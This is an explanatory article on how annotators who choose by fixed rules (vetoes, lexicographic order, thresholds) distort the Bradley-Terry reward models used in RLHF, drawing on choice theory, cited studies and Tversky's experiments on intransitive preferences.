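# When annotators label by explicit rules instead of noisy rational judgment

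## The choice model behind preference learning, and what labelling by rule means

Preference learning is a way of training AI systems on human comparisons. An annotator, also called a rater or labeller, sees two outputs for the same request, such as two chatbot answers, and marks the better one. A developer builds a numerical objective from thousands of these marks and trains the system on it. Developers use this method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as tact or a sense of what to leave out.

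The standard noisy-choice model assumes that people usually pick the better of two outputs, and err more often the closer the two are in value. It therefore treats each label as a noisy measurement of how much better one output is than the other. But annotators often choose by applying a rule, without weighing overall value. The rule may come from their instructions ("an answer with a factual error loses") or from their own habits. The dataset looks the same in either case, with one answer chosen and one rejected.

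### From two answers to a training objective

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the clip that better fitted a short description of the task. Each choice took three to five seconds. About an hour of such comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward formula.

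*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same steps for language models. The model writes two responses to a prompt and an annotator picks one. The developer then fits a reward model, a second network that gives any response a single number, so that chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones. The developer then trains the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This last step can magnify small differences in score, so it matters what the scores mean. At the optimum of the usual objective, training multiplies the odds of response A relative to response B by exp(β × score gap), where the score gap is A's score minus B's and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. With β at 5, a gap of one point multiplies those odds by about 148.

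The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's score is higher by 1, its chance is 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. The log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance to B's, equals the gap. Adding ten points to every score therefore leaves the chances the same.

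Developers infer the scores from annotators' choices by maximum likelihood. For any trial set of scores, the formula gives a probability to each choice the annotators made, and the fitting procedure adjusts the scores until those choices, taken together, are as probable as possible. In practice, it minimises the negative logarithm of that joint probability. If the current scores put A two points ahead, a label for A adds 0.13 to this quantity and a label for B adds 2.13, so a surprising label affects the scores much more than an expected one.

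Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two answers and 73 choose A. The best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), almost exactly 1. If 88 choose A, it is almost exactly 2. In other words, the size of the gap comes from the rate of disagreement. (If all 100 choose A, no finite gap is large enough, which is awkward for labels made by rule.)

Real datasets rarely contain 100 labels for one pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast the formula's use in a public chatbot leaderboard with its use in reward modelling. The leaderboard ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, each response is typically compared with one other response, once. The reward model has to predict scores from features of the text, and it relies on similar pairs elsewhere in the data instead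 of repeated labels for the same pair. The labels also usually omit how large a difference the annotator saw. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, notes that almost everyone reduces graded judgments to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

### What the model assumes

The first assumption is that each output has one score, so if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C. The formula also determines how often A beats C. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each score gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2 and A must beat C about 88% of the time.

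In the model, the probability of choosing one answer over another also depends only on the difference between their scores. A one-point gap between two poor answers must therefore produce as much disagreement as a one-point gap between two excellent ones, whether the gap comes from accuracy or tone.

The choice model also implies that errors shrink towards zero as the reward gap between two clips grows. Christiano and colleagues already doubted this, so they assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. This caps the predicted chance of picking the better clip at 95%.

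Lastly, the model assumes that all annotators share the same underlying score. Sun and colleagues show one way to derive the formula from this, in which every annotator sees the true value of each response plus a personal bias and always picks the response that looks higher. The differences between biases follow a logistic distribution and are drawn afresh for each comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists similar assumptions and adds that they often don't hold in practice.

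In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled a choice between two options as a comparison of two fluctuating impressions. He assumed normally distributed noise, whereas Bradley and Terry's model uses a logistic curve. In 1959 Duncan Luce added the axiom that the relative odds of choosing two options do not depend on which other options are available. AI researchers know this family of models as Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × utility). The parameter β measures the chooser's reliability and ranges from zero (random choice) to infinity (always the best option).

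Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, grant that this model is useful but object that random noise cannot represent the systematic ways people depart from the best choice, such as framing effects and mental shortcuts. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, also call such models too simple. Raising β does not help, because an infinitely reliable chooser always picks the more valuable option, while someone following a rule may pick the less valuable one every time.

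### The rules, applied to one pair of answers

Rule labelling means choosing by a stated or statable procedure over features of the options. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what caused the Great Fire of London and how the fire changed the city. Answer A treats both halves of the question fully but dates the outbreak to 3 September 1666, a day late. Answer B contains no errors, reads more easily and has a friendlier tone, but gives the rebuilding half a sentence. An annotator might rate them out of ten like this:

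| Feature | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Completeness | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Clarity | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Tone | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Weighted average | | 7.7 | 7.2 |

Someone who weighs everything prefers A, narrowly. If the averages served as Bradley-Terry scores, A would win about 62% of the time.

A **veto rule** rejects any option that has a particular feature, whatever its merits. Under the rule "any factual error loses", B wins every time the pair is compared. Written guidelines can be less strict. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) tells annotators that fabricated citations, invented quotations and similar errors will "typically outweigh" an answer's good qualities, and offers the label "Both Fail" for pairs where both answers contain them.

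A **lexicographic rule** compares the options on the most important feature and turns to the next only if they tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second. If accuracy comes first, B wins by 9 to 8 and completeness is not considered. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) used a similar rule in a human audit of model responses, where length, fluency, politeness and formatting counted only when answers were otherwise tied. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) follows a lexicographic rule more closely. For questions that the supplied documents can answer, it compares responses on whether they attempt an answer, then on support in the documents, then on correctness, then on completeness, and the first difference decides. For other questions, only abstaining counts. The procedure kept 1,220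 of 3,600 comparisons as training pairs and discarded the ties.

A **threshold rule** ignores a difference on a feature unless it exceeds a set size. If one point of accuracy is too little to count, the annotator moves on to completeness, and A wins by four points. Combined with a lexicographic order, thresholds can produce cycles of choices, which no single score can reproduce. Sleboda and Sokolowska (2017), in *Measurements of Rationality*, retell an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky. An employer ranks intelligence above experience but notices only sizeable differences in intelligence. Candidates X and Y seem equally intelligent, so the employer chooses X for experience, and chooses Y over Z for the same reason. But Z is noticeably more intelligent than X, so the employer chooses Z over X.

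**Tallying** counts how many features favour each option and uses no weights. Here B wins by three features to one.

A **checklist rule** applies a fixed list of yes-or-no questions to each answer and prefers the one that passes more of them. If each feature must reach 6 to pass, A passes four times and B three, so A wins. If the pass mark is 5, both pass everything and tie. Some checklists instead compare the two answers on each item, and counting the item winners then amounts to tallying. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a benchmark of visual ideas, has its automated judge record a winner for each item and an overall winner separately, so the overall winner need not be the answer that wins more items.

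Choosing by rule is a different procedure from weighing features, not a poor attempt at it. Sleboda and Sokolowska describe three people by the health of their heart, lungs and liver, each scored out of ten. The first person scores 8, 10 and 1, the second 1, 10 and 10, and the third 5, 5 and 5. A weighted sum picks the second person. A lexicographic rule that starts with the heart picks the first. A rule that requires at least 5 for every organ picks the third, who has the lowest total but is the only one with no failing organ. Psychologists call a procedure compensatory if strength on one feature can make up for weakness on another, so the two rules here are noncompensatory. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* suggests one reason people use such rules, which is that some features may reflect different values that have no common scale.

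A single score can sometimes represent a rule. Wichary and Smolen (2016), in *Neural Underpinnings of Decision Strategy Selection*, point out that a weighted sum with steep enough weights behaves like a lexicographic rule. For example, if four yes-or-no features have weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, each weight exceeds the sum of those below it, so the totals rank answers exactly as the rule does. But Bradley-Terry gets the noise wrong. When two answers differ only on the last feature, their scores are one point apart, and Bradley-Terry gives the better one a 73% chance of being chosen, while an annotator following the rule picks it every time.

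### Carelessness, disagreement and bias

Three other things can produce labels that look odd under the noisy-choice model. Careless answering is perhaps the easiest to distinguish from rule-following, if annotators answer the same question more than once. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow from survey research the idea of a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no real opinion. Non-attitudes show low test-retest reliability, meaning that the same person gives different answers to the same item. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Such a filter would keep an annotator who follows a rule, since the rule gives the same label each time.

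People who disagree about values may all be weighing the same features with different weights. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) looked at HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, and set aside pairs on which everyone saw a tie or a slight difference. Annotators diverged on 24% of all examples. That figure alone cannot show how any of them decided, because people with opposed values agree if they apply the same veto, and a difference in method, such as one person tallying and the other not, can cause disagreement even when their values are identical.

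Bias in a holistic judgment is harder to distinguish from a rule. *JudgmentBench* (2026) studied comparisons of legal work. It regenerated the weaker outputs to reverse which output in each pair was longer, then collected 300 further judgments from returning annotators. It estimated that about 66% of the original above-chance preference for better work was associated with length. Length is not purely a distraction, since careful legal reasoning also tends to take more words. A large enough difference in quality can still outweigh a bias this strong, but it cannot change the choice of an annotator whose rule is "take the longer one".

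### Guideline rules and personal rules

A guideline rule comes from the annotator's instructions, while a personal rule is one the annotator adopts unprompted. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors only one or two sentences of instructions per task, which left many choices to personal rules. Later instructions were longer. Lambert cites OpenAI's 2022 instructions for InstructGPT, which take pages to explain how to rank answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and adds that labs normally keep such documents private. An outsider who finds a regularity in the labels therefore often cannot tell whether the developer asked for it. Lambert lists it as an open question whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

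Annotators' personal rules leave traces in their work. *Cascading Biases* (2022) defined measurable signs of several known mental shortcuts in crowdworkers' output and compared them with the same workers' results on psychological tests. However, those workers were writing examples, which is a different task from comparing two finished answers.

The distinction determines what counts as a mistake. An annotator who applies a guideline veto to the Great Fire answers and picks B has done what the developer asked, even if A is the better answer overall, whereas one who always picks the longer answer has replaced the developer's criterion with another. Many cases fall in between because guidelines use words that annotators have to interpret for themselves. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to a second and actionable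 to a third. Each annotator can be consistent, so repeating the questions will not expose the problem.

Comparing annotators with one another may not expose it either. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams. They warn that annotators can agree while all applying the same flawed assumption. If most of a team happened to share a personal rule, their labels would score very well on the usual quality checks.

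## What theory says a reward model learns from rule-followers

When an annotator labels by rule, the fitted scores often rank the answers in the rule's order, but the gaps between scores no longer measure how much better one answer is than another. Some rules, and some mixtures of rules, distort the order too. Much of this follows arithmetically from the Bradley-Terry formula.

### One annotator with a veto

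Suppose an annotator applies the veto "any factual error loses" to 100 comparisons between a correct answer and a flawed one, and picks the correct answer every time. If the reward model scores the correct answer 5 points higher in each comparison, the joint probability of those choices is about 51%. A gap of 10 raises it to about 99.5%, and a larger gap always raises it further. No gap fits best, so the gap keeps growing for as long as training continues. Statisticians call this separation, because one feature, the presence of an error, perfectly separates the winners from the losers.

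Something other than the data has to stop the drift, often the end of training or a penalty on large scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) includes a penalty on the squared scores in its analysis because the fitting problem may otherwise have no solution. For two answers and an annotator who never makes a mistake, a penalty weight of 0.01 yields a gap of about 3.9 between the scores, and a weight of 0.001 yields about 5.8. The size of the gap then depends on the weight the developer chooses, not on the annotator.

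Real annotators sometimes slip. One slip in 100 comparisons gives a gap of ln(99/1), or 4.6, and two give ln(98/2), or 3.9. The gap therefore measures how reliably the annotator applies the rule, not how much the error matters. If one flawed answer misdates a treaty by a day and another recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine, but the annotator slips once in 100 comparisons on each, both score 4.6 points below the correct answer.

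The slip rate may also be higher for dangerous mistakes than for harmless ones. If anyone can see a wrong date but only a pharmacist would spot a wrong dose, annotators might miss the date once in 100 comparisons and the dose 20 times. The reward model then subtracts 4.6 points for the wrong date and 1.4 for the wrong dose, so training pushes the language model away from the harmless mistake much harder than from the dangerous one. At a training strength of β = 5, even an increase from one slip in 100 to two divides the odds of a correct answer over a flawed one by about 34.

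Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), relies on the same logistic formula and has the same trouble when a choice is certain. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a response to this problem. IPO penalises the squared distance between the gap and a fixed target of 1. The best gap is then 0.98 with one slip in 100 choices and 0.96 with two, so the gap stays finite. But the method's target now sets the gap, which is still about the same for the treaty and the medicine.

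### The right order at the wrong distances

A rule that never produces cycles can rank any finite set of answers, and numbering the answers from the bottom up gives scores that match the ranking. If the developer samples every pair equally often and the annotator makes mistakes at the same rate on each, the Bradley-Terry fit recovers the right order, because an answer's total wins rise with its rank. A developer who only wants to pick the best of several answers needs nothing more than this order.

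A Bradley-Terry reward model can learn distances between answers that the annotator's behaviour doesn't support. Suppose the rule ranks A above B above C and the annotator slips once in 100 on every pair. The best fit puts neighbouring answers about 3.9 apart and A about 7.8 above C, so it predicts about two slips in 100 between neighbours and only four in 10,000 between A and C. The annotator is equally reliable on every pair, but Bradley-Terry requires gaps to add up along the ranking, which makes A's lead over C twice its lead over B.

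Lexicographic rules over continuous features pose a more fundamental problem because no real-valued score can represent them, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954. Let accuracy and friendliness each take any value between 0 and 1, and let the rule compare accuracy first. Suppose that some score reproduces this rule.

1. At each level of accuracy, the friendliest answer must outscore the least friendly one. Each level therefore occupies its own interval on the number line.
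2. These intervals cannot overlap, because even the least friendly answer at a higher accuracy must outscore the friendliest answer at a lower one.
3. Every interval contains a fraction, so each level of accuracy could claim a fraction of its own.
4. But one can list all fractions one by one, and nobody can list all the real numbers between 0 and 1. There are too few fractions to go round, so no such score exists.

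The theorem never strictly applies to a dataset, because a dataset holds finitely many answers. A score that puts enough weight on accuracy can reproduce the rule, but a finer accuracy scale requires a larger weight. If friendliness runs from 0 to 10 and accuracy is measured in hundredths of a point, the weight on accuracy must be more than 1,000 times the weight on friendliness. A neural network that gives similar answers similar scores will probably smooth out the resulting sharp changes in score and misrank answers that nearly tie on accuracy but differ a lot on friendliness.

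### A threshold rule that goes round in a circle

Take three answers and an annotator who lets accuracy decide only when it differs by 2 or more, and otherwise picks the friendlier answer.

| Answer | Accuracy | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 |

A and B differ by only one point of accuracy, so A wins on friendliness. B beats C for the same reason. A and C differ by two points, so C wins on accuracy. These preferences form a cycle, like the employer's choices among the three candidates.

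If the developer samples the three pairs equally, each answer wins one comparison and loses one, and the best fit gives all three the same score. The reward model predicts a coin toss for every pair, although the annotator never hesitates over any of them. (The scores stay finite this time, without slips or penalties. Raising A's score to explain its win over B makes its loss to C less probable.)

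Suppose the A–C pair appears three times as often as either of the others, perhaps because the developer prefers pairs that differ clearly. The best fit then places C about 0.64 above B and B about 0.64 above A. It predicts that the annotator will pick A over B about 35% of the time, and the same for B over C, though the annotator always makes both choices. A would rank highest if A–B were the most frequent pair, and B would if B–C were. How the developer draws the pairs can therefore change which option the reward model ranks highest, even when the annotator and the rule stay the same.

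### Two rules in one dataset

Datasets usually pool many annotators, and a pool can go wrong even when everybody in it has a tidy ranking. Suppose that 60% of annotators compare accuracy first, which ranks the answers A, B, C, and 40% compare friendliness first, which ranks them B, C, A. The share of comparisons that each answer wins is then:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
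| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats each rival 60 to 40. Yet with pairs sampled equally, the fit puts B first, about 0.31 above A, and predicts that B beats A 58% of the time. No annotator in either group prefers C to B, so B wins often enough against C to score above A. If the developer had compared only A and B, A would have led by 0.41.

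Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit with uniformly sampled pairs (and the penalty on large scores) always ranks options by Borda count, that is, by their average chance of beating the other options. In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it on every ballot. The theorem covers any hidden context, meaning information that affects the labels but that the reward model does not receive. They give annotators' identities, irrational habits and differing objectives as examples. An unrecorded labelling rule also fits this definition.

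An answer's Borda count equals its average percentile in the annotators' rankings, so it depends on how many alternatives each annotator ranks below the answer and not on how much better or worse those alternatives are. A hypothetical assistant for college applicants illustrates the danger. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their votes train the assistant to mention the grants less often, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

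The paper also shows that if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every option, the fitted order matches the order of average value. Rules break this condition, since a veto on factual errors affects only the answers that contain them. The paper proves that no method can always recover the order of average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested a real mixture, Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. They fitted reward models to each half and to the whole, then scored pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful output. The model trained on the helpful half scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained on the harmless half in 3.7%, and the combined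 model in 25.1%. The combined model's accuracy on helpfulness was 68.2%, not far below the 72.6% of the model trained on the helpful half alone. This is evidence about unrecorded instructions, not about rules as such, because the annotators may have weighed everything relevant to each criterion. But merging labels made under two guideline rules without recording which rule applied would create the same problem.

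Pooling annotators' labels can also teach a model to prefer something that none of them wants. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) simulates two annotators who compare cups of coffee at random temperatures. One likes iced coffee and provides 40% of the labels, and the other likes hot coffee. A model that assumes a single annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee to both. These annotators choose noisily, but strict rules would have a similar effect. If each annotator always chose the cup closer to their ideal temperature, a cup halfway between the two ideals would beat a random cup 75% of the time in this set-up, compared with 70% for the iced-coffee drinker's favourite.

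The same group repeated the experiment with sentences, using 32,768 pairs and two synthetic annotators, one trained on short sentences and one on long ones. The resulting model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator did. As a control, they built a single synthetic annotator that prefers both short and long sentences to medium ones, and the model learned both peaks correctly. So the failure came from treating two annotators as one, not from the two peaks. In the coffee simulation, they separated the two annotators without knowing who gave which label, but the same approach failed on sentences.

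### What the choices alone cannot reveal

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, works out in general when one set of scores can reproduce a table of choices. Xing's subject is attention, not rules. In this model, annotators would recognise the better answer if they looked hard enough, but looking takes effort, and they look harder at some pairs than at others. For each pair,

log-odds = default + attention × value gap

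The default is any influence on the annotator's choice that does not depend on value, such as a preference for a familiar format. The attention multiplier is zero or more and may differ from pair to pair. If it is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, Bradley-Terry works perfectly, because the multiplier only rescales the values.

Xing proves that a set of scores fits the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. If the scores fit, each log-odds is a difference between two scores, and these differences cancel around any loop, as in (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, all paths between the same two answers give the same total, so we can set one answer's score to zero and find every other score by adding up the log-odds along any path to that answer.

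The condition is a harsh one for rule-followers. Give the threshold annotator one slip in 100, and the log-odds around the cycle are 4.6 three times over, which makes 13.8. That is no surprise. But an annotator who ranks A, B, C without any cycle and slips once in 100 on every pair also fails, because 4.6 + 4.6 − 4.6 leaves 4.6. A perfectly orderly ranking can violate the condition merely because its reliability does not grow with distance. (Xing also reports a small but statistically significant violation in public votes on chatbots.)

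Developers can fit scores whether or not the condition holds. Xing shows that when all log-odds are small, the fit amounts to weighted least squares. It picks the scores whose differences come closest to the observed log-odds, giving more weight to pairs that the developer samples more often. The resulting ranking can be wrong even when the majority prefers the better answer in every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators pay little attention to the pairs that involve A and a lot to B against C, so the log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, for some small ε. If the developer samples all pairs equally and sets C's score to zero, A scores 8ε/3 and B scores 10ε/3, which puts the best answer second.

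With ε at 0.4, A beats B in 60% of comparisons, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 88%, and the fit scores B about 0.12 above A. These win rates are close to the 60%, 60% and 100% in the two-rule dataset. Inattentive annotators who share a sense of value can therefore produce almost the same win rates as two groups of strict rule-followers, and the fit ranks B first in both cases.

Xing proves a more general form of this ambiguity. For any values of the answers and any attention multipliers, some set of defaults makes the model reproduce the observed choices exactly. Even without defaults, any values that agree with the majority on each pair still fit, given suitable multipliers. For example, a log-odds of 0.4 could come from a value gap of 0.4 with full attention (a multiplier of 1) or a gap of 40 with a multiplier of 0.01. More labels of the same kind, a bigger network or a prior over rewards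 cannot resolve the ambiguity on their own.

Attention also affects how many labels a developer needs. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two answers is better, with at most a 5% chance of error, and the true gap is one point either way. By Xing's bound, this takes at least 4 labels at a multiplier of 1 and at least 325 at a multiplier of 0.1.

The loop condition and the least-squares result concern only choice frequencies, so they hold for rule-based choices whose frequencies meet their requirements. Both need frequencies strictly between 0 and 1, which an annotator who never slips does not provide. The least-squares result also needs frequencies near one half, which strict rules rarely give. Rules also create an ambiguity much like the one in Xing's model, where annotators can split evenly between two options that differ greatly in value. When a rule acts as a veto, the split can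 be 99 to 1 even though the difference in value is trivial.

The remedies from Xing's model work less well for annotators who follow rules. In that model, closer attention makes the labels more informative about value, and response times help indicate the size of the gap. But an annotator who pays closer attention to a veto only applies it more strictly, so the fitted gap grows while the developer learns nothing more about how much the error matters.

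### What a wrong model of the annotator can cost

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to rule-based labels means using the wrong model of the annotator. Most theory about this kind of error comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their actions in a task rather than from comparisons, so it applies to labelling only by analogy.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various known biases and inferred their goals twice, once with the correct model of the bias and once assuming Boltzmann rationality (noisily rational choice). The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did, and some biases even made inference easier when the model allowed for them. In one case, a short-sighted simulated person walks to a nearby reward because the better one lies beyond their planning horizon. An observer who assumes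 good planning concludes that the nearby reward must be nearly as valuable. Similarly, a veto label is informative to an observer who knows about the veto, because it shows almost without noise which answer contains an error.

No model of human behaviour will ever be perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a small error can make the inferred reward very wrong. The proof constructs hypothetical people, for tasks with continuous actions, whose behaviour is as close to the assumed model as one likes but still produces this failure. The construction changes a person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, and Hong and colleagues consider it too contrived to occur in practice.

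Their second theorem is reassuring because it shows that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. In their experiments, too, the error in the inferred reward was smaller when the assumed model matched the player better. They found this with simulated biases in simple grid mazes and a moon-landing game, and with a model of how ten real people played the landing game.

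Roughly, the condition requires behaviour to respond smoothly to what the person values. An annotator who vetoes any answer with a certain flaw does not meet it, so the guarantee does not cover them. However much they come to care about completeness, the flawed answer still loses, and their labels stay the same.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that an inference method tolerates a person who departs from its model if and only if that person behaves as the model predicts for a harmlessly altered version of the true reward, such as the true reward multiplied by a positive constant. A veto annotator who slips at a fixed rate looks like a noisy chooser who cares only about errors. If the true reward includes accuracy, completeness and tone, no harmless alteration turns it into one that depends only on errors, so the method does not tolerate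 this annotator.

In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues. They conclude that very mild errors in the model of the person can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They object that Hong and colleagues measured the distance between two rewards by their squared difference, which makes a reward multiplied by 0.001 and the same reward multiplied by −0.001 almost identical, even though they rank everything in opposite order. They also object that nobody knows how often strong log-concavity holds. This dispute is about mild errors, but a strict rule is usually more than a mild departure from noisy weighing.

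### Choices close to certainty

Rule-followers also produce win rates near 0% or 100%, where Bradley-Terry's predictions are least stable. Suppose a developer has compared answers X and Y with a flawed answer Z but never with each other. Under Bradley-Terry, the two known win rates determine how often X should beat Y. Say annotators slip once in 100 when they compare X with Z and twice in 100 when they compare Y with Z. That one extra slip makes the scores differ by 0.7, so the model predicts that X beats Y 67% of the time, even though X and Y may be equally good.

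Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that for any model of choice that depends smoothly on score differences, small changes in a near-certain preference can cause arbitrarily steep changes in the prediction for another pair. In their example, Y beats Z 98% of the time. If X beats Z 98.01% of the time, the model gives X about a 50% chance of beating Y. If X's win rate against Z rises by about two percentage points, to 99.99%, the formula gives X a 99.5% chance of beating Y (the paper prints about 96%).

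Xu and Kankanhalli looked for the same instability in a trained language model. They wrote artificial comparisons of dogs, cats and birds, leaving out every comparison between dog and bird. For example, they had the dog beat the cat 99% of the time and varied how often the cat beat the bird. Then they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on each dataset with DPO. Fairly small changes in the data swung its preference between dog and bird from near 0 to near 1. Not all of the swings came where the theory predicted, which they attribute to possible biases already in the model and difficulties in training.

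They describe the result as a trade-off. A developer can represent near-certain preferences faithfully and accept fragile predictions elsewhere, or weaken those preferences and gain stability. They suggest the faithful option for models that only suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain. Annotators for such models are also likely to use many veto rules. In theory, asking annotators to rank three or more answers at a time makes predictions less sensitive, but each label costs more. Their analysis excludes cyclic preferences.

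### Why the method may work anyway

Chatbots trained this way have worked well in practice, which is puzzling given the many ways the training can fail. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this puzzle for the standards of voting theory. One standard is that a voting method should give first place to the Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of its rivals. Bradley-Terry sometimes doesn't, as answer A in the two-rule dataset shows.

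Xiao and colleagues explain this by pointing out that most pairs in real datasets get only one label. When every pair has one label, every recorded win rate is 0 or 1, and they prove that the fit then ranks the Condorcet winner first, even if there are cycles among the other answers. This agrees with the Borda result, because an answer's average win rate is then the share of rivals it defeats. Ranking answers by how many rivals they defeat is an old voting method called the Copeland rule. For pairs with several labels, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing the labels with the majority verdict before training. In the two-rule dataset, this gives A two wins, B one and C none, so A comes first.

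The reply is right about the ranking when a single annotator follows a consistent, cycle-free rule. One label per pair is then enough to recover the ranking, provided that the annotator compares every pair and makes no mistakes. The reply doesn't help with the gaps between rewards, because majority verdicts remove the mistakes that kept those gaps finite. When a threshold rule produces a cycle among three answers, there is no Condorcet winner. Each answer beats one rival and loses to the other, so the Copeland rule declares a tie.

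For mixed crowds the reply is weaker, because it guarantees only the winner according to the labels the developer happened to collect. Suppose each pair gets one label, from an annotator drawn at random from the 60–40 crowd. A then wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24%. Majority verdicts from many annotators would fix this, but they require more labels per pair and remove the minority's rule from the data. Xiao and colleagues themselves show that standard training fails a fairness criterion for subgroups with conflicting preferences.

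The proof treats each answer as having its own score, but a reward model has to generalise across similar pairs. Suppose the training data contains a thousand different pairs, each with a single label, and each comparing a careful, dry answer with a friendly, slightly wrong one. Those labels may affect the network much like a thousand labels for one pair. If 60% of them favour accuracy and 40% favour friendliness, the effect is close to that of a 60–40 split on a single pair, and the Borda problem returns.

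## Interviews and choice experiments on how people compare two options

How much these problems matter depends on how often people choose by rule. To study this, some psychologists collect many choices from one person and work out which procedure would have produced them, while others ask people to explain their choices. Both methods reveal rule-like behaviour, but they give different results about which rules people use and how strictly they follow them.

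### Tversky's gambles and college applicants

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed choices in which anyone using a threshold rule would produce a cycle. The first of his five gambles, a, paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each of the next four paid 25 cents less and won slightly more often, down to gamble e, which paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Cards showed the payoffs as numbers but the probabilities only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences and choose the larger payoff between neighbours, but to choose the safer gamble e over a.

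He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who leaned towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each faced all ten pairs 20 times, and at the end of a session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. Six of the eight produced cycles in their majority choices, always in the predicted direction. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%.

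A Bradley-Terry model fit to this student's choices is almost useless. Each gamble won between 46% and 54% of its comparisons, so the model gives all five nearly the same score and predicts no split more uneven than about 56 to 44 for any pair.

In a second experiment, Tversky had 36 undergraduates choose between college applicants, whose profiles showed percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He told them that intellectual ability would naturally matter most, that the other two had some value, and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. These instructions come close to a guideline rule, since they rank the features and give a reason to ignore small differences. Fifteen students passed the screening, and Tversky built new profiles around the threshold he estimated for each student. About 31% of their triples of choices formed cycles. He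 expected 30% if they used the threshold rule and 20% if they had an ordinary ranking plus noise.

None of the students noticed. A few denied it emphatically and asked to see the record. One, after hearing the rule explained, called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

Because of the screening, these experiments show that cycles can happen but not how common they are. The pattern also depends on the spacing of the options. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed it with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the gaps in probability.

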